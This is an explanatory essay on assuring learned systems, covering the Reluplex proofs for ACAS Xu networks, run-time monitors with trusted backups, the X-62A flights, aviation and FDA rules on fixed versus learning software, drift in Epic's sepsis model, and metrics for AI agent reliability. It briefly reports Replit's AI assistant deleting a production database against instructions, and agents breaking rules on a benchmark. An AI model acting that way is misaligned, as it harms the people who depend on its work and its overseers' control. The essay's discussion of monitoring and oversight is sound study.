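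One of the safety properties they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more. It covers every combination of values in these ranges, which is far too many to test one by one.

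### Checking a whole region at once

A toy network shows how it is possible to check them all. It has one input, x, and two nodes that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, x)  
b = max(0, x − 1)

The output is y = a − b. Suppose an engineer wants to verify that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 3. Testing a thousand values of x would leave all the others untested, so the engineer can instead look for a violation, meaning any x in the range that makes y greater than 1.

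- x is never negative in this range, so a is always equal to x.
- If x is at most 1, b is zero. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is more than 1, b is x − 1. Then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the claim is true for every x in the range.

Reluplex checks whether any input in a given region breaks a property, for networks with 300 nodes that are each either on (passing their value through) or off (giving zero). If every node is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can determine whether such an input exists. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

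Reluplex avoids most of the combinations. It calculates the range of values that each node can have within the region, and a node that can only be positive, like node a in the toy example, needs no second case. For the other nodes, it allows a temporary mismatch between input and output as it searches, then repairs it. It splits a node into separate on and off cases only after repairing that node five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. The head-on property took 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

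If the search covers every possibility without finding a violation, the property holds for the entire region. If it finds one, engineers get the exact input that causes it.

### What they proved, and what they found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. These five show the range of results.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a close, head-on intruder, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
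| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| For the same kind of intruder, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

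The counterexample in the last row was a real fault. For one input, the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 11-hour search confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations.

The 35 failures in the third row reflect the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this bias was acceptable, and they may well have been right. But their decision means that the fault was in the property rather than the networks, and they made it after seeing the result. A regulator would probably want to know who had the authority to make that decision.

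The head-on property is also weaker than it sounds. Even at the lowest speeds in the region, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by three degrees per second, which is far too slow to avoid a collision at that distance. The proof usefully rules out an absurd piece of advice, but it doesn't show that the system prevents collisions. Collision avoidance depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on the lookup table to study this.

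### Proofs and rounding

These proofs apply to networks that calculate with exact numbers. Real computers round their results, as the language-model servers did, and the rounding matters in two places.

The proof program itself can introduce errors. Reluplex may need millions of steps, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than ordinary rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee that every "proved" result is true.

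The other is the aircraft's computer, which may round differently from the arithmetic assumed in the proof. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that rounding can invalidate a proof in practice. They found altered images that fooled a classifier even though a verification program had certified that no change of that size could.

Rounding errors are most dangerous where a property only just holds. If the score for "clear of conflict" is far from the best advisory's score throughout the region, an error in the seventh digit won't change the advice. Engineers can also include the rounding in the proof, but the proof then applies only to the hardware and software whose rounding they modelled, and changing either could require a new proof.

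### Why larger networks are harder

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods, but *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the on-and-off choices still make the search grow exponentially. Later programs improved on this by calculating rough limits on a network's output and splitting nodes only where the limits were too loose. By 2021 the best of them could answer nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions in under two minutes each. In 2022 an annual competition for such programs included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses.

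The difficulty of a proof depends on how much of the input space it covers as well as on the size of the network. The questions about the 138-million-parameter classifier concerned tiny changes to individual photographs. Proofs that cover a large part of the operating domain still mostly concern small networks like those in ACAS Xu. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove that small changes would have little effect anywhere in the input space, they had to compare two copies of the network, which doubled the number of nodes, and they succeeded only with small networks.

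The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and repeat their calculations for every token. They also multiply variables by one another, so fixing each node as on or off no longer makes the problem linear. Better algorithms may overcome some of these difficulties, but I expect it will be harder to state what to prove. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five numbers, but nobody knows how to write "a request for help with a crime" as limits on a string of tokens.

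### A monitor and a trusted backup

Engineers don't always need to prove anything about the network. They can run a simple monitor beside it that switches to a controller they already trust when the aircraft gets close to a limit. This is usually called run-time assurance.

Suppose a network is flying an aircraft that must stay above a minimum height. The trusted controller can pull out of a dive with an upward acceleration of a. If the aircraft is descending at speed v, and the handover takes t seconds, it needs about this much height to recover:

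h = vt + v²/(2a)

An aircraft losing height at 100 metres per second descends 50 metres during a half-second handover and another 167 metres while accelerating upward at 30 metres per second squared to stop the descent. The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft is at least 217 metres above the minimum altitude, plus a margin for any speed it could gain during the handover.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works. The network could be frozen, choose at random or retrain itself in flight, and the aircraft would still stay above the minimum, provided that the network can't interfere with the monitor. The monitor and the backup are short conventional programs of the kind that DO-178C suits well. Determinism is still important, but only in these two programs, where it is easy to achieve.

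In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) propose a similar approach for generative models. They argue that training can't anticipate every situation in which a model will run, so something has to measure and correct its behaviour during use. Engineers learned to control jet engines by measuring a few important quantities, without ever having a complete mathematical description of the engine. Aircraft instruments measure known quantities such as altitude, but it's much less clear which quantities would show that a language model was about to give harmful advice.

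The main weakness of monitors is that they only work for dangers that engineers can express as limits on things they can measure, such as height, speed or distance. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado did not exceed any such limit. It misidentified the aircraft. To correct a target recogniser reliably, a monitor would have to be better at recognising targets. A monitor also fails if its sensors fail, and it needs a safe backup to switch to. A pilotless aircraft can climb away from the ground, but one that is avoiding two other aircraft at once may have no safe default.

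### The X-62A

The best-known aircraft to fly under learned policies is the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified two-seat F-16. The Air Force built it to imitate the handling of other aircraft, so it already had a way to let an experimental computer fly it safely. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, the system disconnects the computer and returns control to a safety pilot and the normal F-16 flight controls. The pilot can also disconnect the computer at any time.

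Networks trained by reinforcement learning first flew the aircraft in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two planes came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights.

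The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Repeating the full set of DO-178C checks each time would have made this very hard. The protection around the experimental software made such rapid change tolerable, regardless of what the networks contained.

The X-62A's twenty-one flights provide little evidence about rare failures, and the people on board were part of the protection. An airline could not easily have two test pilots supervise every network. The flights are good evidence that engineers can safely test a policy they don't fully understand, but weaker evidence that such a policy is ready for use without someone watching it.

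### What regulators allow

American and European regulators now distinguish systems that finish learning before release from those that learn in flight. The FAA's roadmap, first released in August 2024, calls them "learned" and "learning" AI. Developers can test a learned system before it flies, and any retrained version has to go through safety assurance again. With a learning system, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so the evidence would have to concern the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

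EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has been stricter. In November 2025 it proposed general rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, linked to the EU's AI Act. According to the agency's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal does not currently permit learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would have to train systems offline, introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, and monitor performance in service. EASA (2026) later consulted until August on technical guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

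This caution has some precedent in the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams, after a control system that adjusted its own settings in flight got stuck in an oscillation. The control system had no neural network, and other problems contributed to the crash. However, an aircraft with a damaged wing could benefit from a controller that learns how it now handles. NASA tested this idea in the 2000s with a modified F-15 whose neural networks adapted to simulated damage. A ban on learning in flight gives up that benefit, though a monitor might recover some of it.

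The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude the ACAS Xu networks even where engineers have proved how the networks will behave. Such a proof would satisfy someone who cares mainly about behaviour. The pilots' demand still makes sense for investigators, who also have to explain failures that nobody thought to rule out.

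### The industry standard

The engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a standard, ARP6983 (also called ED-324), to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. According to slides on a draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue would cover only systems that don't adapt in use, that were trained offline on examples with known answers, and whose failure would be no worse than level C. A second issue would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, while EUROCAE's website gave a target of 31 December 2026.

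The same website says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. This is a strange description of the frozen networks the standard covers, and the committee's slides say that a deployed model is software that is either correct or not. The website may mean that training involves chance, or that nobody can trace how the network works. The FAA's description of learned AI as "fixed and deterministic" conflates two properties, as the medical regulators' definition of "locked" did.

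The draft's limits produce some odd results. Developers normally build collision-avoidance software for airliners to level B. If regulators held networks like those in ACAS Xu to that level, the networks would be too critical for the standard's first issue, despite the proofs. The first issue would also exclude the X-62A's policies because they were trained by reinforcement learning, even if their parameters never changed in flight. But a frozen image classifier for a less critical task could qualify without any proof, as long as its developers met the standard's requirements for data, process and measured performance.

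## Medical software: from locked algorithms to pre-approved change

Like the aviation agencies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, began by distinguishing software that stays fixed after release from software that keeps learning. It now relies on that distinction much less. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a set of future changes in advance, then make them without applying again, as long as each new version passes the agreed tests.

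### The 2019 discussion paper

By 2019 the FDA had authorised several devices that used machine learning, but typically only those with "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input and do not change with use. Manufacturers normally had to submit a new application for any significant change. This worked for occasional releases, but an algorithm that learned from each week's patients could soon give different answers from those the agency had reviewed, and nobody could prepare or review an application for every update. In its discussion paper, the FDA accepted that the traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive" technologies.

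The paper described a spectrum from locked to continuously learning algorithms, and noted that the quality of the evidence depends on the same factors across the spectrum, such as the test methods and whether the test data suit the task. It proposed that manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. One part of the plan would describe how the algorithm might change, as a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would explain how the manufacturer would make each change and control the risks.

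In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA treated "locked" as a matter of degree. It described a device updated once a year or less often as "primarily 'locked'", at the opposite end of a range from devices that adapt continuously.

### What a plan contains

The 2024 guidance recommends three documents. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, preferably only a few. It also states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

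The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and not release that version.

The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, and each time accepted a loss of up to two percentage points in the share of tumours found. After ten updates, a device that originally found 90% of tumours might find only 70%. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this. Reviewers of a learning weapon could use the same safeguard against many small changes.

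FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as it still finds enough cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. A retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the drug that patients receive for the scan. This change needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention it and it could affect safety.

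A manufacturer can't use a plan to change what its device is for. The 2019 paper gives the example of software that uses photographs of skin to manage the healing of scars. The manufacturer could not use its plan to turn this software into a tool for diagnosing melanoma, because a mistake would have far more serious consequences. The 2024 guidance also rules out most changes to the diseases or patients a device covers, because the FDA would find it hard to judge the safety of such changes in advance. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell.

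### Legal basis and use so far

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no further application. FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025 to replace the December 2024 version. A plan should still include the planned changes, the methods and an assessment of their impact. The guidance covers all three main routes by which the agency authorises devices (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), and plans remain optional.

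Most manufacturers have not used predetermined change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. More than half of those 28 were in radiology.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, is one device that has been updated under a pre-approved plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). The developers kept test patients out of the training data and checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

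Fibresolve is still a locked device between updates. As of April 2019, the FDA had not authorised any fully adaptive algorithm, according to Hogan Lovells' *An Intelligent Approach for Regulating Medical Device AI* (2019). The agency's guidance now covers devices that update themselves, and the agency advises manufacturers to set firm limits on how much automatic updates can change a device. But public examples of authorised devices that keep learning on their own while treating patients are hard to find. In practice, pre-approved change plans seem mainly to have helped manufacturers release new locked versions faster.

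The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after release if they have a pre-approved change plan, but hospitals' own checks are inconsistent. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and that only 61% of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect declines.

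### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, so hospitals want to catch it early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered them a model that warned staff about patients at risk. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies facts from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a risk score. It was much simpler than a neural network, and it always gave the same score for the same record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it without prior FDA review, so its problems are evidence of how a frozen model can perform in practice, but not of how well the agency reviews locked devices.

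*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

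Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). That works out to roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis.

Much of the gap between the two sets of results came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but argues that a definition based on billing codes is imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful.

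The same weights also performed very differently at different hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external tests. In some of these hospitals, the model may never have been good at predicting sepsis as doctors define it, so none of this means that it got worse over time.

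### A second version, trained at each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts, while the old one ran in the background.

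The new version was better at all four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Each health system had adjusted the new version to its own past patients before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from the new design.

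Local differences were still large. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 out of 100 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss many patients or overload its staff with alerts.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A rule that favoured fixed software would allow those organisations to keep the worse model.

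### How a frozen model drifts

A frozen model can also become less accurate because its surroundings change. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's original model in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because it was raising too many false alerts. Many patients now had fevers from the virus rather than from the bacterial infections that usually cause sepsis. Across 24 US hospitals, the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. (Michigan was using the model again before it moved to version two.)

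A change in the mix of patients can make alerts less useful even if the model recognises each kind of patient as well as before. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis.

| Patients with sepsis, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 42 | 93 | 31% |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

If the hospital opens a clinic that brings in many healthier patients, it could move from the first row towards the second. A much larger share of the alerts would then be false, and nurses might start ignoring them.

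Changes in record-keeping or medical practice can do similar damage. If a laboratory renames a blood test and nobody updates the link to the model, the model may treat the result as missing. When doctors order blood cultures only for patients they are worried about, an order may be a strong sign of infection. If the hospital starts testing every new arrival, an order becomes a very weak sign, but the model's weight for it stays the same.

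Retraining is probably the safer choice when a change looks lasting, the hospital has enough recent cases with reliable diagnoses, and the new version performs better than the old one on recent patients whose data were not used to train it. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan can list data drift as a trigger for retraining. In the first weeks of the pandemic, Michigan could hardly have had enough such cases, so switching the model off was reasonable.

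But retraining can go wrong if the model has affected its own training data. Suppose it correctly flags a patient, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then looks like a false alarm. If the hospital retrains the model on many such records, it will learn to give similar patients lower scores. Doctors will get fewer warnings about them, and some will develop sepsis that early treatment would have prevented. A model that retrained itself every night could get worse in this way for some time before anyone noticed.

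### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of this kind of feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

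The Act covers both frozen systems and those that keep learning, because Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", not one that must. High-risk systems of both kinds have to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release. Those that keep learning must also follow the rule on feedback loops.

The Act also exempts some planned changes from a new assessment, much as the FDA's change plans do under section 515C in the United States. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. The Act gives less detail than the FDA's guidance about how to test each new version.

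The Act's definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, but its duties for medical devices have not yet taken effect. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it also proposed removing medical devices from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements and regulating their AI through medical device law instead.

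### Choosing the right measure

One objection to change plans is that they are only as good as their performance measures. Suppose the developers of Epic's first model had a plan that let them release any new version that better predicted sepsis as recorded in billing codes. They could have followed the plan and improved the score every year while doctors still got their warnings too late.

Even with a better definition of sepsis, the results still depend on what the testers count. Wong and colleagues assessed the second version both per visit and per individual score, which the model recalculated every 15 minutes.

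| Health system | AUC by visit | AUC for sepsis within 4 hours | Scores above the threshold per correct 4-hour warning | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 69 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 60 | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.86 | 24 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 43 | 20.0% |

The visit-based figures suit a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch. A nurse who has to respond to each alert would care more about the fourth column, though hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats for several hours.

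The last column covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. The study excluded them because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for such patients. The exclusion was reasonable for judging the model as Epic intended it to be used, but it removed nearly a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If a plan had the same exclusion, successive versions could be approved without any evidence of how the model performed on the patients who arrived sickest.

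The model can also influence the measure used to judge it, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Their study did not test whether the model saved lives.

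Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose a version that is no better than the current one has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA's guidance helps by requiring a record of failures, because an inspector would be suspicious of a pass that followed 19 failures.

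Most of these problems affect frozen devices too. A manufacturer can win approval for a frozen model based on a poor performance measure, and the model may then stay in use for years. With a plan, the manufacturer must at least state its measure and pass mark before it sees the results, and the FDA can object to either.

The objection is strongest when people discover after approval that the measure is wrong. A plan lets the manufacturer keep releasing updates against the old measure, whereas without one, each significant update needs a new application that gives the FDA another chance to question how the manufacturer measures success. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so correcting a bad measure takes more paperwork than continuing to use it. The FDA could reduce this problem by giving plans an expiry date, after which the manufacturer would have to justify its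 measures again using evidence from patients.

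## Measuring how predictable AI agents are

A pre-approved change plan needs a pass mark. A language-model agent's task completion rate is the obvious choice, but it doesn't measure how predictably the agent fails. Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks can be very different to work with, because one may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other may occasionally fail on any task. Researchers have begun to measure such differences, so regulators can ask about them as well as about whether the software is deterministic or learns in use.

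### Nine successes in ten

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run of a task, and the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agent needs a 98.7% chance of success on each run to have a 90% chance of eight straight successes. Researchers write the chance that all k runs succeed as pass^k. A less strict measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For this agent, pass@8 is above 99.99999%.

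The 43% figure depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Agent A below has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on nine out of ten tasks and always fails the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a randomly chosen task | 43% | 90% |
| Chance of succeeding on eight different, randomly chosen tasks | 43% | 43% |

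A company that gives its agent a stream of different requests will see the same number of failures from A and B. But once the company knows which tasks B can't do, it can give those to a person. It can't do that with A, although trying again will usually work if someone notices the failure and can undo it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests leading models on questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. It measures whether a model answers correctly every time, over repeated runs and close variants of each question, rather than whether it can solve a hard problem at least once.

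Under this standard, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

### Twelve metrics under four headings

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer the most complete set of measures so far. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess equipment, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. "Reliability" usually means how often an agent succeeds, but they use it as an umbrella term for these four concerns and try to measure it separately from success rate.

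**Consistency** has four metrics. The simplest, outcome consistency, comes from running each task several times and recording the share of runs that succeed, p. The score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An airline agent that approves the same valid refund request in five runs out of five scores 1. If it approves four out of five it scores 0.36, and if it approves three it scores 0.04. With only five runs, the metric is a little generous. An agent whose success on every task was a coin flip would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks would come out four-to-one or five-to-nil by luck.

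Two more metrics compare the actions the agent takes on different runs. Suppose it searches, reads and then writes on one run, and reads, searches and then writes on the next. It used each action equally often on both runs, so its score for the mix of actions is 1. The metric for the order of actions counts the single changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it takes two changes in a sequence of three, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The last consistency metric measures how much the time and money used vary between runs. If the standard deviation of each is half its average, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

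**Robustness** is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for rephrased instructions, tools that sometimes fail, and data in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". If success drops from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. The ratio compares only totals, so an agent that failed the same number of tasks after rewording, but completely different ones, would still score 1.

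**Predictability** here means how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. This is narrower than forecasting by any specified observer, because the agent itself makes the forecast, and does so after finishing the task.

**Safety** concerns broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. A language model reads the record of each run, looks for violations and grades the errors by severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is

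1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An agent with minor violations in 10% of its tasks gets a safety score of 0.975, and so does one with severe violations in 2.5%. Most companies would much prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide rare disasters, such as when Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks and no others would score 0.99, so it makes sense to look at the number of severe violations too.

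### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the remaining 26.

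Those errors had made the agents look less predictable than they were, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's predictability score.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. GAIA's tasks on the open web give an agent many more ways to go wrong than τ-bench's airline tasks, which limit it to a small set of tools.

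The components moved at different speeds:

- Outcome consistency stayed low in all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, though the tests covered only some of the changes that happen in practice.
- Casual rewording, with typos and abbreviations, still caused large drops for some models, especially on GAIA.
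- The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong.

The consistency tests ran at temperature zero where possible, so that any variation would come from sources such as server load. But reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings, which may include deliberate randomness. GAIA uses the live web, where pages can change or fail to load between runs, so a low consistency score on GAIA could partly reflect the web rather than the agent. An earlier preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, so older figures for that metric may be wrong. The conference version corrects the error.

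Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability would solve these problems in an agent that never fails, since such an agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Newer versions of the models they tested have since been released, so the exact levels they measured are probably out of date. However, *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, notes that leading models can still fail at tasks people consider simple.

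How much unpredictable failure matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works autonomously.

### Stated confidence and actual success

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. The following example shows an invented agent's results on 100 tasks.

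| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | None |

The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks:

1 − (0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.90

A different agent could get a perfect 1 by giving 64% confidence every time, since 64 of the 100 tasks succeed, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is the same statistic as the AUC used for the sepsis model. With ties counted as half, the agent in the table gets 0.64, while the agent that always gives the same number gets 0.5, the same as guessing. If a company sent the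 20 tasks with the lowest confidence to a person, the agent in the table would succeed on 70% of the remaining 80, compared with 64% of all 100.

The third metric, the Brier score, combines the other two. It takes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages it over all tasks and subtracts the average from 1. The squared error is the same one that gave 0.21 for the biased coin. Both agents score 0.77, because the first agent's better discrimination almost exactly offsets its overconfidence. The overall reliability score uses only the Brier score for predictability, so it would not show the difference between them.

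In the experiment, recent models were noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration), especially Anthropic's Claude models, although most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. They were not much better at picking out the tasks they get wrong (discrimination). Discrimination improved on τ-bench from a low base but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers helped most models no more than setting aside random ones.

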